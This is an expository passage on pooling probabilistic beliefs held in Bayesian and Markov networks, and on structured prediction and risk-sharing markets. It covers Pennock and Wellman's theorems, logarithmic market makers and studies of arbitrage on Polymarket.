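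Each person gives a probability of 0.25 to each of the four combinations of causes. If both causes happen, the two people disagree about $A_3$. The geometric average of 0.225 and 0.025 is 0.075, both with $A_3$ and without it, so this combination gets a weight of 0.15. The other three combinations keep their 0.25 because the two people agree about them. After rescaling, the probability of both causes is 0.15 / 0.90, or 0.167. Each cause separately has a probability of 0.444. The causes have become dependent, because the product of their separate probabilities is 0.198, not 0.167.

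The disagreement about the effect has therefore lowered the pooled probability that both causes happen, even though each person put that probability at 0.25, which the linear pool would have preserved. In the school example, where snow is the common cause, the same kind of disagreement does less harm. It can change the pooled probability of snow, but the closure and the flight delay remain independent given snow.

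### Pooling each table separately

A modeller might hope to avoid calculations over whole states by pooling the networks one table entry at a time. Pennock and Wellman showed that the result can depend on which way the arrows point. Suppose $A_1$ is the parent of $A_2$, and two people have these tables:

| Probability | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
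| $A_2$ if $A_1$ happens | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $A_2$ if $A_1$ doesn't happen | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The averaged tables give a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.300, that both events happen. If both people reverse the arrow without changing their beliefs, their probabilities are 0.56 and 0.70 for $A_2$, and about 0.143 and 0.914 for $A_1$ given $A_2$. Averaging these tables gives a probability of 0.63 × 0.529, or 0.333, that both events happen.

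Their second impossibility theorem extends this to other rules. No rule that pools each table separately, and whose result depends only on people's joint distributions, can satisfy both unanimity and non-dictatorship. The proof uses the fact that the events can be put in any order. An event's table contains its plain probability if the event comes first, and can contain its probability given all the other events if it comes last. The rule would therefore have to give the same answer whether people pool before or after adding up states, and whether they pool before or after learning evidence. Given unanimity, only linear pools meet the first requirement and only logarithmic pools meet the second, and Genest had proved in 1984 that only a dictatorship meets both.

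### Why Markov independencies survive

The logarithmic pool does preserve every agreed Markov independence. A short argument works when no state has a probability of zero. In that case, a distribution fits a Markov network exactly when it is a product of factors, one for each group of events that are all linked to one another. Write person $i$'s factor for group $C$ as $\phi_{i,C}$. The logarithmic pool is then

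$$\Pr_0(\omega) \propto \prod_i \Bigl(\prod_C \phi_{i,C}(\omega)\Bigr)^{\alpha_i} = \prod_C \Bigl(\prod_i \phi_{i,C}(\omega)^{\alpha_i}\Bigr).$$

The right-hand side again has one factor for each group, so the pool fits the same network. In the school example, one group contains snow and the closure, and the other contains snow and the delay. In the strike example, all three events form a single group. The Markov network already links snow to the strike, so it contains no independence that pooling could remove.

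*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) lists independence preservation among the properties of this pool. The example with two causes shows that, for three or more events, that claim must be limited to Markov independencies.

### Building the consensus network

If people disagree about the structure, the group's Markov network needs a line wherever at least one person's network has one. Pennock and Wellman gave this recipe for people who start with Bayesian networks:

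1. Turn each network into a Markov network, linking parents where necessary.
2. Combine all the lines in one network.
3. Triangulate it, which means adding lines until every loop of four or more events has a shortcut.
4. Put arrowheads back in an order that suits the triangulation.

The result is a decomposable network that can represent the logarithmic pool. Pennock and Wellman didn't claim it was the smallest such network or that the logarithmic pool was the best rule.

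Their algorithm fills in the probability tables from the last event to the first. The last event has no children, so the algorithm pools its table directly. In the example with the reversible arrow, the two people's odds on $A_2$ given $A_1$ are 2/3 and 4. The geometric average of these odds is 1.63, or a probability of 0.620. For an earlier event, the algorithm pools people's probabilities given the event's parents and children, then uses Bayes's rule to remove the children. This gives $A_1$ a probability of 0.489, whereas pooling its table directly would give 0.5.

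With $n$ people, $m$ events and at most $q$ parents per event in the consensus network, the running time is $O(nm^2 2^q)$. For three people, 20 events and two parents, $nm^2 2^q$ is 4,800, far below the number of states.

The algorithm is fast when $q$ stays small, but its running time can grow exponentially when $q$ grows. This is consistent with the proof in *Graphical Models for Groups* that answering queries about either pool is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Triangulation can increase $q$ by adding many parents, even if everyone starts with the same sparse network. In a 10-by-10 grid of events, for example, nobody needs to give any event more than two parents, but the triangulated network has an event with at least ten.

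Representing the linear pool generally takes a fully connected network, which needs as many numbers as the full joint distribution. But a modeller can keep people's networks separate, compute the probability of an event in each one and average the results. Conditional probabilities are harder because the average must weight each person's conditional probability by the probability that person gave to the condition. Pennock and Wellman proved that computing even a single entry in the linear pool's conditional probability tables is NP-hard when everyone's network has the same arrows.

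### Does agreed independence matter?

Years earlier, the philosopher Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner had questioned the aim of preserving independence that everyone agrees on. In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (1983), they argued that such independence is often an accident of the numbers. Suppose everyone gives three horses in a race chances of 4/9, 2/9 and 1/9 of winning. Then "the first or second horse wins" is independent of "the second or third horse wins", because the chance that both are true is 2/9, which equals 2/3 × 1/3. No bettor would care about this independence. Lehrer and Wagner conceded that independence can matter in other cases, such as repeated trials.

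This objection is weaker against Pennock and Wellman's theorem, which covers only the events a modeller chose to include. If the modeller draws no arrow between two such events, that is usually a deliberate judgment.

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, use an example to defend preserving independence. One forecaster puts the chance of rain in Riga at 40% and the chance that a biased coin lands heads at 20%. The other puts them at 55% and 60%. Both consider the coin irrelevant to the weather. But if their distributions are averaged, learning that the coin landed heads raises the chance of rain from 47.5% to about 51%, so the forecasters should be willing to pay to see the coin toss. Elkin and Wheeler call this absurd and recommend representing the group's opinion by a set of distributions instead of one.

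Whether it is absurd to treat heads as evidence about the rain depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies. If one forecaster is right about both the coin and the rain, heads is evidence about the rain because it favours the forecaster who expected it. If skill with coins is unrelated to skill at forecasting rain, the objection holds. The objection doesn't affect the logarithmic pool here, since there are only two events.

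Tammet and colleagues also show that equally weighted geometric pooling is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence. If the reports rest on independent evidence and both people started from even odds, multiplying their odds is the right method. Reports of 30% and 80% then give 63%, compared with 57% for geometric pooling. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider people who revise one opinion after hearing from a peer and then adjust their other opinions to match. They favour multiplying odds because it is the only standard rule under which the order in which people hear from their peers never affects the result.

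Multiplying whole distributions would also preserve Markov independencies, because the factor argument works for any positive weights, even if they don't add up to one. But it would violate unanimity. If two people both said 80%, their combined belief would be 94%.

### Agreeing on the structure first

Two years before Pennock and Wellman's paper, the statisticians Álvaro Faria and Jim Smith found a way around Genest and Wagner's theorem. Their 1997 paper, *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, assumes that the group has already agreed on a decomposable structure and on the order of its variables. (A chain graph is a network that can contain both arrows and plain lines.) The group then pools the conditional distributions piece by piece with a form of logarithmic pool, which preserves the agreed structure.

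Faria and Smith called proportional dependence on states "a strong and rather arbitrary requirement", especially with many variables, and imposed it only within each piece. They also required that pooling before learning give the same result as pooling after it, but only for evidence that leaves the agreed structure intact.

Faria and Smith's method allows a person's weight to differ between variables, whereas the ordinary logarithmic pool gives each person a single weight for all of them. A meteorologist could have the most weight on snow and an airline manager the most on delays. Pennock and Wellman's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because Faria and Smith let the result depend on the agreed order. In the reversible-arrow example, the group would have to choose the arrow's direction before pooling.

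### Fusing networks without their probabilities

Later computer scientists have mostly studied how to combine the networks' structures, leaving the probabilities until afterwards. Strict fusion keeps only the independencies that all the networks share, much as Pennock and Wellman's recipe does, and the combined network is often too dense to use. Researchers measure this density by treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest group of mutually linked events in the triangulation that makes that group smallest. The computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with treewidth.

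In *Genetic Algorithms for Tractable Bayesian Network Fusion via Pre-Fusion Edge Pruning*, Torrijos, Gámez and colleagues (2025) give an example with 99 networks that have the same sparse structure and one that contains many spurious links. Strict fusion essentially reproduces that one network. They instead look for the network with the smallest average distance from all the inputs, subject to a limit on treewidth, which reduces the average number of differing links from 5.94 to 0.06.

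Torrijos, Puerta and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Greedy Algorithm for Scalable Bayesian Network Fusion via Minimum Cut Analysis*, remove links from the strict fusion without setting a treewidth limit in advance. Their algorithm scores each link by the average number of connections one would have to cut to separate its two events in the input networks, then removes the links with the lowest scores. In simulations where several parties learned networks from their own data, the consensus was closer to the true structure than the average input network was, and about the same size.

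These methods suit a group that suspects some of its networks contain errors. But a pruned network can treat two events as independent when some members have good reason to think they aren't, and may then be unable to represent the logarithmic pool of the members' beliefs.

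## Sharing risk with fewer securities: proofs and working markets

When an opinion pool loses an independence that everyone accepted, the modeller ends up with a denser network. In a market, the same loss can leave people without a security they want to trade. In 2000, Pennock and Wellman looked for conditions under which a market built from a sparse network still shares risk as well as a complete market.

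### One security for each table entry

A structured market for the school example needs five securities, one for each table entry: one on snow, two on the closure (one if it snows, one if it doesn't) and two on the flight delay. In a chain of 20 events, each the parent of the next, the first event needs one security and the other nineteen need two each, for a total of 39. A complete market for the same events needs 1,048,575. If every pair of the $M$ events is linked, the structured market has $2^M - 1$ securities and is complete.

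The five securities in the school example let people bet on a school closure given snow, or on a flight delay given snow. They can't reproduce a contract that pays only if the school closes and the flight is late. The traders' risk-neutral probabilities determine whether anyone would want that contract.

### How trading brings people into agreement

Write $y_i(\omega)$ for trader $i$'s wealth in state $\omega$, and $u_i'$ for the value of an extra dollar at that wealth. The trader's risk-neutral probabilities are

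$$\Pr\nolimits_i^{RN}(\omega) \propto \Pr\nolimits_i(\omega)\,u_i'\bigl(y_i(\omega)\bigr).$$

Risk-neutral probabilities change with every trade, because trades move wealth between states. The two bettors in the 1997 model believed that $A$ had probability 0.5 and 0.8, and the first sold 0.693 securities to the second at a price of 2/3. The buyer is now 69.3 cents richer if $A$ happens than if it doesn't. With $c = 1$, an extra dollar is worth $e^{-0.693}$, or half, as much to the buyer if $A$ happens as if it doesn't, which halves the buyer's risk-neutral odds on $A$ from 4 to 2. The seller is 69.3 cents poorer if $A$ happens, so the seller's risk-neutral odds double from 1 to 2. Odds of 2 are a probability of 2/3, which equals the price, so neither bettor wants to trade further even though their beliefs about $A$ still differ.

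If two people's risk-neutral probabilities for an event differ, both benefit from a small trade at any price between the two. In equilibrium, everyone's risk-neutral probabilities must therefore match the market prices of all available securities. In a complete market, this means that everyone agrees on every state and no beneficial trade remains. With fewer securities, people may still disagree about a combination of events that no available security covers.

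### Counting prices and independencies

Suppose that, in equilibrium, every trader's risk-neutral distribution has all the independencies that the network encodes. Pennock and Wellman proved that the traders then agree about every state, by counting equations. A distribution over $M$ events has $2^M - 1$ unknowns. If event $j$ has $q_j$ parents, its securities supply $2^{q_j}$ prices. Its independence from the other earlier events supplies another $2^{q_j}(2^{j-1-q_j} - 1)$ equations. Together they make $2^{j-1}$, and adding up the events gives

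$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} 2^{j-1} = 2^M - 1.$$

In the school example there are seven unknowns and five prices. The other two equations come from independence, since the closure doesn't affect the probability of a delay either when it snows or when it doesn't. In the 20-event chain, 39 equations come from prices and 1,048,536 from independence. The result also follows without counting equations. The prices fill in the network's tables, and multiplying table entries gives the probability of each state, so traders who agree on the tables and the network agree on the whole distribution.

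If someone now introduced a security on a closed school and a late flight, the existing prices would already determine its price, and nobody would want to buy or sell any at that price. The structured market is therefore operationally complete, because even if every missing security were added, no one would trade.

But a designer would have to know the traders' risk-neutral independencies in equilibrium before any trading takes place. Pennock and Wellman sketched a way for traders to find the structure themselves. The market opens with one plain security per event. Anyone willing to trade an event conditionally on an earlier one, at the current price of the event's plain security, opens a new market for that bet and may close it after losing interest. A fee for opening markets would discourage those that bring little benefit. Pennock and Wellman did not prove that this process would settle.

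### When agreement about the world is enough

A more natural assumption is that people agree about which events are really independent. Pennock and Wellman proved that this agreement is enough if everyone has constant absolute risk aversion and the network is decomposable, so that it encodes only Markov independencies.

The proof relies on exponentials turning sums into products. Each security in a decomposable market depends on an event and its parents, which are all linked to one another. In the school example, a trader's total winnings are therefore a sum of two parts, $f$, which depends on snow and the closure, and $g$, which depends on snow and the delay. Under exponential utility, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to

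$$e^{-c(f+g)} = e^{-cf}\,e^{-cg}.$$

Multiplying the trader's beliefs by these two factors changes the probabilities but leaves the closure and the delay independent given snow. They stay independent after any trades at any prices, including in equilibrium. The logarithmic pool preserves Markov independencies because of the same property of products.

### Testing the assumptions

People usually bring their own risks to a market, and these must also fit the network. Suppose a travelling parent has to pay for emergency childcare only if the school closes and the flight is late, and an extra dollar is worth three times as much to the parent then as otherwise. If it snows, the parent's risk-neutral probability of a delay is 60% with the school open but about 82% with it closed. No trade in the five securities can remove this dependence, because their payoffs contribute only factors of the two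 permitted kinds. An insurer with no such stake could profitably sell the parent a contract on both events happening, but the market doesn't offer one.

Logarithmic utility also breaks the result. Take the two people from the first pooling example, who agree that $A_1$ and $A_2$ are independent but give them different probabilities, and suppose that each starts with $100. In a complete market, the prices would be the linear pool of their beliefs, and the first person would end up with these amounts:

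| Outcome | First person's final wealth |
|---|---|
| Both happen | $68.49 |
| Only $A_1$ happens | $87.72 |
| Only $A_2$ happens | $135.14 |
| Neither happens | $151.52 |

$A_1$ makes this person $66.64 poorer if $A_2$ happens and $63.80 poorer if it doesn't. A plain security on $A_1$ makes the same difference in both cases, so a market with one security for each event can't reach this allocation. The mismatch is less than three dollars, which suggests that little is lost here. Pennock and Wellman hoped that structured markets would often come close to the optimum even where their theorems don't apply.

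Constant absolute risk aversion isn't enough for networks with unlinked parents, such as the snow and the strike. If traders disagree about how two independent causes affect a flight, the causes would generally be dependent under a complete market's prices, as they are under the logarithmic pool. A market designed as if they were independent would then lack a security that traders want.

Even when a small market shares risk optimally, working out its implied prices can be hard. In the school example, a plain security on a late flight should cost 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 20 cents. An outsider who saw it on sale for 15 cents could buy it and resell it to the traders at a profit. But anyone who can find the right price in every such market can do Bayesian inference in general, which is #P-complete, or as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Counting them is thought to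 be harder than finding one. Standard methods of inference are fast, though, in decomposable networks with few parents per event.

Five years later, in *Graphical Models for Groups*, Pennock and Wellman wrote that "most of our results are negative". They concluded that, except in fairly restrictive settings, building a market around agreed independencies may not help people share risk, because trading changes the independencies visible in their behaviour.

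### Markets in simple assets

A more recent theorem seems to rule out compact markets. *Simple Market Structures are Incomplete* (Gierlinger and Milán, 2023) proves that no collection of "simple" assets is complete, however many assets it contains. An asset is simple if it depends on some of the relevant risks but not all of them. Such assets are common because they keep contracts short. A firm with ten suppliers, each of which may fail to deliver, could insure against each one separately with 20 clauses in total, whereas a contract covering every combination would need 1,024.

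In their main example, two people face three independent risks: rainfall, shipping disruption and timber prices. Each is equally likely to turn out well or badly. The first person earns 4 if the number of bad outcomes is odd and 2 if it is even, and the second earns the reverse. Their combined income is always 6, so both could have a certain 3. The market offers every contract on any two of the risks, yet in equilibrium nobody trades. Knowing two outcomes doesn't reveal whether the total number of bad ones is odd or even, so the contracts are useless to them. With logarithmic utility, each person's uncertain income is worth as much to them as a certain 2.83.

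This is consistent with the 2000 paper, which uses a different standard. Gierlinger and Milán call a market complete if it can produce every possible pattern of payoffs. Most structured markets fail that test, as Pennock and Wellman acknowledged. Operational completeness requires only that the people trading have no beneficial trades left. The two people in the example hold identical beliefs and agree that all three risks are independent. If they had exponential utility, they would meet every condition of Pennock and Wellman's theorem except the one about existing stakes, and they would still have beneficial trades they couldn't make. The condition on stakes is therefore a serious restriction, since many real losses come from several things going wrong at once.

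### Market makers that use Bayesian networks

Most later work kept the network but pursued a different goal. Its designers wanted forecasts, and they used an automated market maker instead of waiting for traders to find one another. The usual choice is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If the market maker has sold $n(\omega)$ securities on state $\omega$, and $b$ is its liquidity setting, the price of that state is

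$$p(\omega) = \frac{e^{n(\omega)/b}}{\sum_{\omega'} e^{n(\omega')/b}}.$$

The sum again runs over every state. Chen, Goel and Pennock (2008), in *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments*, applied this rule to the American college basketball championship, in which 64 teams play 63 games. The tournament can unfold in $2^{63}$ ways, or about nine billion billion. The market maker can afford to cover them all because it can lose at most $b$ times the natural logarithm of their number, which is about $4,367 when $b$ is $100. Calculating the prices is harder, and Chen and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard if people can bet on any combination of results.

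They made it manageable by restricting the bets. People could bet that a team would win a particular game, that it would win the game if it got that far, or that it would beat a given opponent if the two met. These bets preserve a tree-shaped network whose arrows run from the final back to the first round. The bets can also make the results of separate first-round games dependent, although most people would consider them independent. If the market accepts only the third kind of bet, the games remain independent.

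In *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks*, Pennock and Xia (2011) explained these results by showing that each trade with the market maker is a logarithmic pooling step. If someone buys $\Delta b$ securities on an event, the market maker multiplies the price of every state in which the event happens by $e^{\Delta}$, then rescales. This is the same as pooling the old prices, with a weight of 1, and a second distribution that favours the event, with a weight of $\Delta$ (the weights don't have to sum to one). If $b$ is 100, for example, buying 50 securities on an event priced at 50 cents raises its price to about 62 cents.

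Because logarithmic pooling preserves Markov independencies, Pennock and Xia were able to work out exactly which securities leave a decomposable network intact. For each event, whether changing its outcome would change the security's payoff must depend only on the event's direct neighbours. Any security on events that are all linked to one another meets this condition. In the school example, people can trade securities on snow and the closure together, but a security on the closure and the delay would make those two dependent given snow. Pennock and Xia also proved that if people can trade every event separately without changing the network, the network must be decomposable. The market maker can then update its tables efficiently using Pennock and Wellman's pooling algorithm.

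Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, turned this approach into working software at George Mason University. They wrote that existing systems listed every joint state, so they could handle only about 20 related yes-or-no questions. Their program also tracks what each trader would own in every state, in a similarly compact form. A trader who holds one contract paying $10 if $A$ happens and another paying $10 if it doesn't is certain to receive $10, and should be able to use that money for new bets. The program finds the state in which a trader would be poorest and permits any bet that keeps the trader's wealth in that state at or above zero.

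The George Mason group ran two public forecasting markets of this kind, DAGGRE and SciCast, with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Sun, Laskey and colleagues (2014), in *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, sped up the accounting by storing only the questions each trader had bet on. Their method was much faster than checking every combination when a trader's bets shared many questions, and slightly slower when they shared few. Both papers tested how fast the software ran, not how accurate the forecasts were or how well traders shared risk.

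### Arbitrage on Polymarket

A market maker with a single joint distribution keeps related prices consistent automatically. Polymarket uses separate order books, so traders have to find and correct inconsistencies themselves. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated that traders made about $39.6 million from such corrections in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. Nearly all of it came from contracts on a single question, such as one for each candidate in an election, where the prices should sum to a dollar.

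Links between separate questions, the kind a Bayesian network would represent, accounted for very little. An example is the link between a market on who will win a state and one on the margin of victory. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to search 46,360 pairs of markets on the American elections of November 2024. After an automatic check and a manual review, 13 pairs met their definition of a logical link. The profits they list for these pairs total about $95,000.

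Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found a total of $291,424 for the same year, which is far smaller because they counted only profits they could tie to a specific way of locking in the gain. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each trader's purchases over a much longer period and allowed some unlikely outcomes to be missing. They also included $10.6 million from mismatches between the "yes" and "no" sides of the same contract. Gebele and colleagues left these out because Polymarket shows the two sides as mirror images of one order book. They found only 20 mismatches in a week of data containing 308 million messages, and attributed them to faults in the data feed.

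Their study also shows that prices are more logically consistent when traders can exploit inconsistencies immediately. If exactly one of three candidates will win, "not A" and "not B" together pay the same as one dollar plus "C wins". Polymarket lets traders convert the first pair into the second before the election, but not the second into the first. In a sample of hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could exploit by conversion, and 2,098 in the opposite direction, where traders would generally have to tie up money until the result. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, found that basketball markets had too few orders at the mispriced levels for anyone to make large riskless profits.

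### Accurate prices and shared risk

A market without arbitrage has prices that are consistent with one another, but it may still lack the contracts people need. The rainfall, shipping and timber market has no arbitrage, yet both traders remain exposed to a risk they could have eliminated.

Pennock and Wellman ended the 2000 paper with a plan to test whether structured markets make risk sharing more efficient even when traders don't meet all the theoretical conditions. There seems to be no published report of that test. It would have to compare how well off the same traders are in a structured market, a complete market and perhaps a market with only one security per event. Prices alone aren't enough for this comparison, because how well off traders are also depends on the risks they bring to the market and how much they dislike those risks.

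A record of accurate forecasts can't replace such a test, because a play-money market may forecast very well without insuring anyone. Conversely, the two bettors who trade at 2/3 have shared their risk optimally given their beliefs, even if the event happens only one time in ten.
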